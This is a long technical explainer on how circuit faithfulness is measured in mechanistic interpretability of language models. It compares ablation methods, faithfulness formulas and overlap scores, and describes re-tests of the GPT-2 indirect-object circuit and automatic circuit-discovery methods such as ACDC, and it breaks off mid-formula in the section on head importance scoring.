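# Circuit faithfulness metrics in mechanistic interpretability: why overlap and ablation scores can disagree

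## How circuits are defined, ablated and compared

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. Much of their work on language models consists of searching for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers claim accounts for its behaviour on one task, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. They usually test such a claim in one of two ways. They can disable everything outside the circuit and call the circuit faithful if the behaviour survives. Or they can count the parts the circuit shares with another circuit, such as one found earlier by hand or the circuit for a different task.

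Ablation means disabling parts of a network, and overlap is the number of parts two circuits share. Ablation and overlap scores often agree, but a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other, because overlap gives every part the same weight while an ablation score depends on what the parts do when they run together. This matters because people use overlap to support conclusions about behaviour. They have taken high overlap with a hand-made circuit as evidence that an automatic search method works, and high overlap between two tasks' circuits as evidence that the model solves both tasks the same way.

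### The model as a graph

Circuit researchers most often study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. It processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each head and block takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns this total into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

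The input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so researchers can redraw the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and the MLP blocks, plus one node for the model's input and one for its output. An edge carries one node's output into a later node's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses a definition in which a node's input is the sum of the outputs of all nodes with an edge to it. Edges can therefore skip layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) notes that many researchers draw connections between non-adjacent layers even though the code that runs the model doesn't compute each one separately.

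Drawn this way, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The number of edges is so much larger partly because a head takes in the residual stream at three places. Its query and key inputs settle which token positions it draws from, and its value input settles what it carries over, so each earlier node has three separate edges into each later head. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, break the total down:

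- 28,512 edges run from one head to another.
- 3,744 connect a head with an MLP block or with the model's input.
- 78 run among the MLP blocks and the input.
- 157 lead into the output, one from every other node.

*Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) gives the same two totals, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) starts from the same 28,512 candidate edges between heads.

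But these counts depend on how the model is divided into nodes and edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every node a separate copy at each token position. On short sentences about two people, this produces roughly 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and more than 25 million in the larger Llama-3-8B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), whose circuit became the standard example in the field, also separated token positions, but it left the MLP blocks out of the search and described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Edge counts and overlap scores can't be compared directly when they come from graphs defined in different ways.

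### Clean and corrupted prompts

In this literature, a task is a set of prompts and a way of scoring the answers. Hanna and colleagues pair each prompt, the clean input, with a near-copy, the corrupted input. The clean input elicits the behaviour. For example, after "The keys on the cabinet", the model should continue with a plural verb such as "are". The corrupted input keeps the same form but changes the detail that determines the answer, so after "The key on the cabinet" the correct verb is "is".

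The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Wang and colleagues used it for indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When several answers are right, as when a war that began in 1741 may end in any later year of the century, researchers subtract the total probability of the wrong answers from that of the right ones. Conmy and colleagues favour the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved, whichever answer is right.

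Some corrupted prompts remove the model's preference for the correct answer, while others reverse it. When Hanna and colleagues corrupt an IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name, "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely and the logit difference drops to 0.03. The singular "key", by contrast, reverses the model's preference between verb forms. The two kinds of corruption are easy to confuse, but the choice between them has a large effect on faithfulness scores.

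### What each kind of ablation removes

To ablate a signal, researchers let the model run and swap in another value at the chosen place. They mostly choose from three.

Zero ablation replaces the signal with a vector of zeros, which removes everything it carried, including whatever is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later nodes may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

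Mean ablation replaces a signal with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant. For example, if a head writes a name, its mean output no longer indicates which name, but still indicates that a name is coming. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, and averaging over those would have preserved the repetition, which is a clue to the answer. They also averaged within one sentence template at a time, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

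Resample ablation replaces a signal's value with the value it takes on another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that, like mean ablation, it deletes what varies across prompts and keeps what doesn't. Unlike mean ablation, it also inserts a specific false value, such as a different name or year. The other prompt can be drawn at random or can be the matched corrupted prompt. Li and Janson call the matched case counterfactual ablation, because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so its values still carry some information about the original.

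Li and Janson also explain why the choice of ablation method matters. Replacing a signal can hurt the model by deletion, where later nodes lose information they need, or by what they call spoofing, where later nodes get information that is false or clashes with their other inputs. Only the harm from deletion reflects how much the component contributed. Suppose one component carries the only information that settles a choice between two equally likely answers. Without that information, the model should split its probability evenly, which raises its loss by a finite amount. If the component's value is instead taken from a prompt with the opposite answer, the model gives all its probability to the wrong answer, and its loss is infinite under the usual loss function.

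They tried to measure how much of the damage from ablation is spoofing, meaning harm done by the inserted value. For each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, they searched for the constant that does the least harm on IOI when it replaces the component's output. This constant carries no information about the prompt, so the deletion is as complete as under zero or mean ablation. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 11% of that under zero ablation. This suggests that most of the loss under the standard ablations comes from spoofing.

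A toy case from Niels and Iván, two researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, shows how the choice of ablation can determine whether a circuit passes a test. In their example, a group of nodes produces the same non-zero output on every prompt of the task. A circuit that omits the group will probably fail under zero ablation but do fine under resample ablation, since the replacement equals the original output. Whether the group belongs in the circuit depends on whether supplying that constant counts as part of the task, and Miller and colleagues conclude that a task can't be separated from the ablation used to test it. On the IOI circuit, choices of this sort can move the score from below 0% to above 100%.

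### Running the circuit alone

The test itself is mechanical. In the version of Hanna and colleagues, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every node's output. Then the model runs on the clean prompt, with one change at every node:

**input to a node = Σ [ k·z + (1 − k)·z′ ]**

The sum runs over all edges into the node. For each edge, z is the source node's output on the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and k is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Edges in the circuit therefore pass on the current output, and all others pass on the corrupted one. The formula reproduces the clean run if the circuit contains every edge and the corrupted run if it contains none.

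The signal z matches the clean run only when all of the source node's inputs are clean. A source node later in the model may have received corrupted signals through edges outside the circuit. Its output is then a mixture of clean and corrupted signals, which it passes on to later nodes.

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes rather than edges, replacing the output of every node outside the circuit. Each remaining node could still send its output to any other remaining node, including along connections that the circuit doesn't contain. This makes node ablation a looser test of a circuit specified edge by edge.

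### Two formulas for faithfulness

After the run, one can compare up to three scores: the circuit's score m, the full model's score b on clean prompts, and the full model's score b′ on corrupted prompts, with the clean prompt's answer still counted as correct.

The plain ratio is m/b. Wang and colleagues reported a ratio of 87% for their IOI circuit, whose average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56. A ratio above 100% means that the circuit favors the correct answer by a larger margin than the model does, and a negative ratio means that it scores the wrong answer higher. A higher ratio doesn't mean a better circuit, because GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the correct name's logit, and a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the model it is supposed to describe.

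The normalised score is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's and b′ is the corrupted run's. It is 0 for a circuit that scores the same as the corrupted run and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. Hanna and colleagues use it because their tasks have scores on very different scales.

If b′ is zero the two formulas are identical. If it is far from zero they can part company completely, and the gender-bias task of Hanna and colleagues is a good case. The model reads "The nurse said that", and the score is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The corrupted prompt has "man" in place of "nurse" (for professions with a male stereotype, the pronouns trade places and "woman" goes in). GPT-2 small scores b = 0.88 on the clean prompts and b′ = −3.22 on the corrupted ones. Now take an imaginary circuit that scores m = −1.17:

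- Normalised: (−1.17 + 3.22)/(0.88 + 3.22) = 2.05/4.10 = 50%.
- Plain ratio: −1.17/0.88 = about −133%.

Both calculations are correct. The circuit has covered half the distance from the corrupted score to the clean one, but on average it still scores "he" above "she" after "nurse". With these baselines, the logit difference becomes positive only above 79% on the normalised scale. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach at least 85%. On this task, that threshold corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.27, which is 30% of the full model's by the plain ratio.

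Repeating the calculation for all six of their main tasks shows how much the result depends on the corrupted baseline. The two baselines come from Hanna and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated for a hypothetical circuit with a normalised faithfulness of exactly 50%.

| Task | Clean score b | Corrupted score b′ | Circuit's score m | Plain ratio m/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (IOI) | 3.80 | 0.03 | 1.92 | 50% |
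| Hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 33% |
| Greater-Than (end year of a war) | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.18 | 22% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Capital–Country | 6.12 | −6.72 | −0.30 | −5% |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | −1.17 | −133% |

A faithfulness percentage means little unless you know which formula produced it and how the corrupted prompts affect the answer. It is also usually an average over many prompts, so overshoot on some can hide undershoot on others.

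### Overlap, and why it can mislead

The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of nodes (or edges) that belong to both circuits divided by the number that belong to at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Node and edge IoU can differ greatly. Two circuits with the same nodes but no edges in common have a node IoU of 1 and an edge IoU of 0. The overlap expected by chance also differs. Two random sets of 50 nodes from GPT-2 small's 158 will share about 16, for an IoU of 0.19, while two random sets of 300 edges from its 32,491 will share about three, for an IoU below 0.01. Hanna and colleagues check for chance overlap with a hypergeometric test, which gives the probability that two random circuits of the same sizes would overlap at least as much. Differences in circuit size also limit IoU. A 100-edge circuit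 contained entirely within a 400-edge circuit has an IoU of only 0.25 with it.

An invented circuit shows the more basic problem. Let circuit A have ten edges:

- input → MLP 0
- MLP 0 → head 1, MLP 0 → head 2, MLP 0 → head 3
- head 1 → head 4, head 2 → head 4, head 3 → head 5, head 4 → head 5
- head 4 → output, head 5 → output

Suppose that A is fully faithful, and that circuit B is the same except that it has an edge from MLP 0 to head 4 instead of the edge from the input to MLP 0. B's normalised faithfulness is 0, because nothing in B connects the clean prompt to the rest of the circuit. MLP 0 receives only the corrupted signal, so it and the heads produce their corrupted outputs, and the model ends up exactly at b′. Yet the two circuits share nine edges out of eleven, an IoU of 0.82, which most people would take to mean that they are nearly identical.

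Discovery methods sometimes miss the edge from the input to MLP 0, as in this example, and Hanna and colleagues single out that edge as often crucial. Before computing faithfulness, they delete nodes with no incoming edge in the circuit until no such nodes remain. In B, this removes MLP 0, then heads 1 to 3, and then everything else. The IoU would be 0 after this pruning, compared with 0.82 before it.

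In the opposite case, two circuits barely overlap but are both faithful. This requires a model with a spare route. Suppose that heads 6 to 10 are wired just like heads 1 to 5, and that the output is correct if either group delivers the answer. Circuit C has the same edge from the input to MLP 0 as circuit A, but runs its other nine edges through heads 6 to 10. A and C share one edge out of nineteen, an IoU of 0.05, and each is fully faithful. (This assumes corrupted prompts that cancel the answer. If they reversed it, the route outside the circuit would push the output toward the wrong answer.) The low overlap doesn't mean that either circuit is wrong, but each includes only one of the model's two routes.

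Real models have backup paths. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. *The Hydra Effect* describes the same thing for whole layers, where a later layer appears to take over the function of an earlier layer's attention heads after they are ablated.

Wang and colleagues saw that faithfulness can't detect this kind of omission, and proposed two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it still matches the full model after any set of the circuit's nodes is removed from both. It is minimal if, for each of its nodes, removing some set of other nodes makes that node's contribution large. Circuit A isn't complete, because removing its heads from both leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still works through heads 6 to 10. A circuit of realistic size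 has too many possible sets to check them all, so in practice researchers check a sample.

More than one circuit in a model can pass every test. Niels and Iván describe a model in which one node does the whole task while two others add +1 and −1 to the result and cancel out. The working node alone is faithful, complete and minimal by these definitions. So are all three nodes together, because removing just one of the cancelling nodes makes the answer wrong. The IoU between these two circuits is one third.

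## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, measured again in other ways

Miller and colleagues call the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small the most studied circuit in any language model. Its published faithfulness score is 87%, but researchers who changed small details of the test got very different scores for the same circuit.

### The task and the 26 heads

An IOI sentence introduces two people and then names one of them again as the giver of something. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with common first names, places and objects. Each template has an ABBA order, in which the name to predict comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave"), and a BABA order, in which the giver comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave").

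On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since the sentence can also continue with words such as "the" or "her". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model and task, possibly because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name has a higher logit than every other word.

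A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out this rule, and they sort the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy the giver's name to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Find the earlier occurrence of the repeated name |
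| Induction Heads | 4 | Find it by recognising a repeated sequence |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Mover Heads are disabled |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to a chosen destination with the signal it sends when the model reads a sentence with three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They identified the three Name Mover Heads by using the output as the destination. They then identified the S-Inhibition Heads by using the query inputs of the Name Mover Heads as the destination, and continued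 this way towards the input.

Further experiments showed what the S-Inhibition Heads pass on. They carry two clues, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. When Wang and colleagues swapped in false clues, the logit difference came out at roughly

**2.31 · p + 0.99 · n**

where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the position of the other name, and n is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The model relies on position more than twice as much as on the name.

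The count of 26 heads makes the circuit's boundary look more definite than it is. Wang and colleagues write that they chose the eight Backup Name Mover Heads arbitrarily, taking heads whose effect exceeded 2% once the Name Mover Heads were disabled. They counted 28 heads in a workshop version of the paper. The exact choice of backup heads barely changes how the circuit behaves, so it has little effect on ablation scores, but it does affect overlap scores. Removing all eight backups, which don't normally deliver the name, would leave 18 of the 26 heads, an IoU of 0.69 with the published circuit.

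### The original test

The 87% figure comes from a test in which each head at each token position is a separate node. The circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the rest and left the MLP blocks running normally.

They also tested a cruder circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It has the Name Mover and S-Inhibition Heads, two Induction Heads, two Duplicate Token Heads and the Previous Token Heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The node IoU between the two circuits is 0.5, so a researcher who used the full circuit as the reference would give the smaller one a much lower score, even though its average logit difference is closer to the model's.

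Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better on completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Only the cruder circuit failed this test when heads were removed in random sets or whole classes. Both circuits failed when the sets were chosen by a search for the most damaging ones. For the larger circuit, the search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

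Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation by predicting the model's behaviour. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary something, and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, but the experiment supports their explanation of the mechanism without relying on any choice of ablation.

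### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to make.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zeros, noise, a mean, or the value from another prompt | Mean |
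| Token positions | All positions, or those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Remove signals from a clean run, or restore them in a corrupted run | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made all six choices the same way. Some options are hardly practical. For example, the number of paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they left path-by-path ablation out of their own experiments.

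If the circuit is right, ablating everything outside it on a clean prompt should preserve the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself should destroy it. On a corrupted prompt, restoring the circuit's clean signals should recover the behaviour, and restoring all the other clean signals instead should have no effect. Researchers use both preservation and recovery to show that a circuit reproduces the model's output, but recovery is the looser test because a node's restored signal can also leave through edges outside the circuit.

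Miller and colleagues argue that scores are sensitive to all six choices, but their IOI experiments vary only three: token positions, component and value. They also vary the number of prompts used to compute each mean, the order of the names and the method of averaging the results, none of which is among the six.

### What moved the IOI score

The largest question was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, so in their test a Previous Token Head, for instance, could feed a Name Mover Head directly, although the circuit has no edge between them. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, scores rose substantially. In the version closest to the original claim, with specific edges at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%.

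The score went up even though edge ablation removes more of the model than node ablation. The extra connections kept in the node test must have been lowering the logit difference on balance, so the circuit overshoots without them. The original score was near 100% partly because of connections that the published circuit leaves out.

This median can be compared with the 87% only cautiously, because it summarises scores on single prompts, whereas the 87% is a ratio of two averages. The rise from nodes to edges is safer to interpret, because Miller and colleagues measured both in the same way.

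Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001 on a t-test) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, without the circuit's distinction between positions, also consistently lowered the scores.

Miller and colleagues also found that faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. A likely reason is that an average over a few sentences still carries traces of their particular names, which push the model towards a wrong answer, much as resampling does. With more sentences, these traces cancel out. If so, part of the gap between 87% and 100% does not depend on which heads are in the circuit.

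BABA prompts also scored higher than ABBA prompts throughout, so a researcher who tested only one order would report a different score for the same circuit. Researchers use these scores to decide which parts to include in a circuit, so Miller and colleagues think a different method might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. That is plausible, but Miller and colleagues didn't repeat the original search by hand to check.

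### Two more circuits: docstrings and athletes

The same kind of re-test produced equally large changes on two other circuits. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The function's first line lists its arguments, the text below describes them one by one, and the model has to supply the name of the next argument. They added extra arguments to rule out simpler strategies, such as counting lines, and on this version of the task even the full model picks the right name only 56% of the time.

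Miller and colleagues scored this Docstring circuit by the share of prompts on which the right name gets the highest logit. When they ablated edges, mean ablation gave much better scores than resampling. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions greatly lowered the score, whether they ablated nodes or edges, whereas on IOI the position-specific test had given the higher scores. They conclude that a significant part of the Docstring circuit's computation happens at positions its description leaves out.

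*Docstring official*, part of the documentation for the auto_circuit library that Miller and colleagues released, says that the token positions come partly from the programmer's own reading of the original post, which didn't specify all of them. One of the post's authors looked over the positions briefly and found them reasonable, but some of the drop may still come from this reconstruction and not from the circuit.

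The node and edge versions in the library also differ by more than the type of ablation. The node version keeps eleven heads and all their outgoing edges, including three heads added to improve performance. The edge version keeps 24 edges, which involve only six heads. A difference between the two scores therefore mixes the effect of a stricter test with the effect of dropping five heads. (Keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's source nodes is called source-level evaluation, and researchers measured in 2026 how much it can inflate a score.)

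For the third re-test, Miller and colleagues used a circuit from *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts. The model is given a prompt saying that Tiger Woods plays golf and then has to name the sport of another athlete, such as Phil Simms. An answer counts as correct if the right sport gets the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball.

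The circuit's accuracy depended heavily on the type of ablation, and under resampling it got every answer wrong. The reason is easiest to see in a model with all its signals ablated. Replacing the signals with their means leaves nothing to distinguish one athlete from another, so the model is right about 33% of the time, the rate for random guessing among three sports. If the signals instead come from a prompt about Babe Ruth, the model answers "baseball" even when the question is about Phil Simms. The corrupted prompt in these experiments always names someone from a different sport, so that answer is always wrong and accuracy is 0%. The model has no information about Simms in either case, but resampling also gives it false information, a kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing.

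The 0% for the circuit therefore shows only that whatever information the circuit contains about the athlete couldn't outweigh the false signals from the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who wanted to locate the recall of the fact rather than find a complete circuit.

### Averages that hide errors

Each of these scores summarises many prompts, and the result can depend on whether one averages or divides first. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One can also compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Here are both methods on two invented prompts.

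| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit as a share of the model | 75% | 300% | 187.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25/2.25, or 100%, and the average of the ratios is 187.5%. The circuit's logit difference is too low by 1 on the first prompt and too high by 1 on the second. These errors cancel in the ratio of the averages, while the average of the ratios gives most of the weight to the second prompt, on which the model itself barely preferred one name. The average size of the error is 1, or 44% of the model's average logit difference, and would be more informative than either percentage.

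On the real IOI data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. These outliers exaggerate the difference between the circuit and the model because their denominators are tiny. For example, if the model separates the names by 0.01 and the circuit by 2, the ratio is 20,000%.

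Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a few outliers can't explain the spread. A circuit can match the model on average and still misrepresent it on most individual prompts. Miller and colleagues worry that researchers may have partly tuned such circuits so that very high scores offset very low ones, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

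### Searching for the worst prompts

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, went looking for those worst cases. They took the IOI and Docstring circuits and a published circuit for Greater-Than, the task of completing the end year of a war. For each task they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, a million pairs in all. On each pair they resample-ablated every edge outside the circuit and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. This is 0 if the two give every next token the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

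They ran the test in two ways. In the main version, any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one, so an IOI sentence about a kiss at the house might receive signals from one about a drink in the garden. In the other, the two prompts matched as they had in the original data, which for IOI meant the same place and object but different names.

| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
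|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

It is debatable whether the figures for unrelated pairs count against the circuits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that nothing in the explanation by Wang and colleagues depends on the place or the object, so replacing them shouldn't matter. Replacing them is a fair test of the explanation, but KL divergence covers the whole output, and a change of place or object may shift the probability of words that have nothing to do with choosing between two names. Researchers also found these circuits with matched prompts, so the mixed test is stricter than any earlier check.

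The matched results are therefore more damaging. The average IOI divergence falls to about a ninth of what it was, but the worst case is still more than 15 standard deviations above that average. The sentences that produce the worst cases are ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model's top prediction is "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob", the giver.

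In the worst of the mixed pairs, Sean goes to the house with Tiffany and then gives a basketball to someone. The model strongly predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction is "them". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to someone, so "them" is the natural ending. The signals from outside the circuit have changed the answer from a name to a pronoun.

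uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the IOI circuit does especially badly on romantic objects. Their lists of the ten worst pairs support this to different degrees. With matched prompts, eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which make up only three of the eight objects in the data. With mixed prompts, the number is six, and four of those are the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss. Those ten mixed pairs also have another feature in common: the right answer is always a woman's name and the corrupted prompt names only men. Gender may therefore explain some of what looks like romance. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all million mixed pairs by object, kisses and necklaces still came out badly, but so did some combinations that weren't romantic. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, though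 they haven't identified such a part.

The Docstring circuit has a more obvious weakness. In seven of its ten worst mixed pairs, the corrupted prompt is the same function, which has "file" as an argument. The circuit tends to answer "file" in these pairs, even though the clean prompt has no such argument. The Greater-Than circuit did best. Its ten worst mixed pairs combine a late start year, such as 1694, with a corrupted prompt that starts in the year 01 of some century, so almost any ending is possible. In all ten, the circuit and the model still agree on the most likely answer.

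The largest divergence in a sample doesn't limit how badly a circuit might do on new prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many prompts are enough to bound a high percentile. For example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample can serve as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. This bound fails only if at least 99.5% of the sampled values fall below the true 99th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,049 independent samples, the bound holds with 95% probability. A million pairs built from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts aren't independent, so the researchers cautiously treat them as 1,000 samples. The bound doesn't cover the worst 1% of cases, or kinds of prompts that the templates never produce.

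### Which choices the claim settles

Some of these choices follow from what the researchers claim. If they describe a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate every other edge. If they say that a head acts at particular token positions, the test should keep the head only at those positions. Miller and colleagues insist on both points, and by that standard neither the IOI nor the Docstring circuit was properly tested when first published. Wang and colleagues specified edges for the IOI circuit but ablated nodes. Heimersheim and Janiak specified edges and positions for the Docstring circuit but used neither in their overall test. The IOI score of well over 100% therefore counts against the circuit as published and doesn't just reflect a different preference about method.

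The appropriate replacement value depends on what the task includes. Zero ablation is suitable if the IOI circuit should include the components that make the model predict a name next, and mean ablation over similar sentences is suitable if it should cover only the choice of name. No comparable argument favors mean ablation over resampling. Resampling adds a competing answer, but averaging can give later nodes a blend of activations that no real sentence would produce.

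The choice of direction and set also depends on the question. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is enough for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit tests whether the model needs it. The two answers can differ in a model with backup heads. A larger sample of prompts gives a better estimate of the mean, so there is little reason to use seven sentences where hundreds are available.

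The choice of ablation also affects overlap scores, because the reference circuit was itself found using one kind of ablation. If the discovery method used another kind, the two circuits may differ even when each is correct under its own ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny compiled models, where the correct circuit changes with the ablation.

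## Compiled transformers whose correct circuit is known

A low overlap score can mean that the search method failed or that the reference circuit is wrong, and the two are hard to tell apart when people found the reference circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues concede that their reference circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. One way to avoid this problem is to build a model whose algorithm is known in advance.

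*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer without training. Researchers still take reference circuits from such programs, for example for the semi-synthetic benchmark models in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that work on each position separately become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. Tracr converts the program to a graph and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a block or head, assigns these to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and produces the weights.

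The example that matters most here is X-Proportion. At each position, the program outputs the share of tokens up to and including that position that are the letter x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The program has three steps:

1. Mark each position 1 if its token is x, and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
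3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The compiled model has two layers with one head each. The first layer's MLP block carries out step 1, and the second layer's head carries out steps 2 and 3. The first layer's head and the second layer's MLP block do nothing, and are there only because every layer must have one of each.

### Three search methods

Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion and a second program, Reverse, which reverses a list, to test three automatic methods. Their own is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works as follows:

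1. Start with the whole graph as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output node and work back towards the input.
3. At each node, ablate one incoming edge by giving it the value it has on a corrupted prompt.
4. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's. If the increase is below τ, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Go on until every edge has been tried. The edges that remain are the circuit.

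On language models, the test in step 4 is

**KL(model, circuit without the edge) − KL(model, circuit) < τ**

where KL is the KL divergence. The compiled models output numbers or lists instead of probabilities, so there Conmy and colleagues used the distance between the two outputs.

The threshold τ controls the size of the circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a run with τ = 0.0575 returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are enough to do the task, but their node IoU with the published circuit is only 9/26, or 0.35. A run with τ = 0.00398 returned 443 edges, including many that involve heads outside the published circuit.

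ACDC also handles redundant paths poorly. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which an MLP block gives the right output if either of two heads is active. When ACDC ablates the first head's edge, the output doesn't change because the second head is still active, so ACDC permanently removes the edge. The second edge is then essential, and ACDC keeps it. Which edge it keeps depends only on the order in which it tests them.

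The second method is Subnetwork Probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) developed in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* to find out what a language model already encodes about grammar. They trained a mask over the model's weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for every weight it left in place, and set the masked weights to zero. Conmy and colleagues put the mask on nodes instead, and let it move each node's output between its clean and its corrupted value.

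Head Importance Scoring comes from research on shrinking models. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used gradients to estimate how much the loss depends on each head, and removed the heads with the lowest estimates. In the version of Conmy and colleagues, the importance of a node is

**average of | (z − z′) · ∂F/∂z |**

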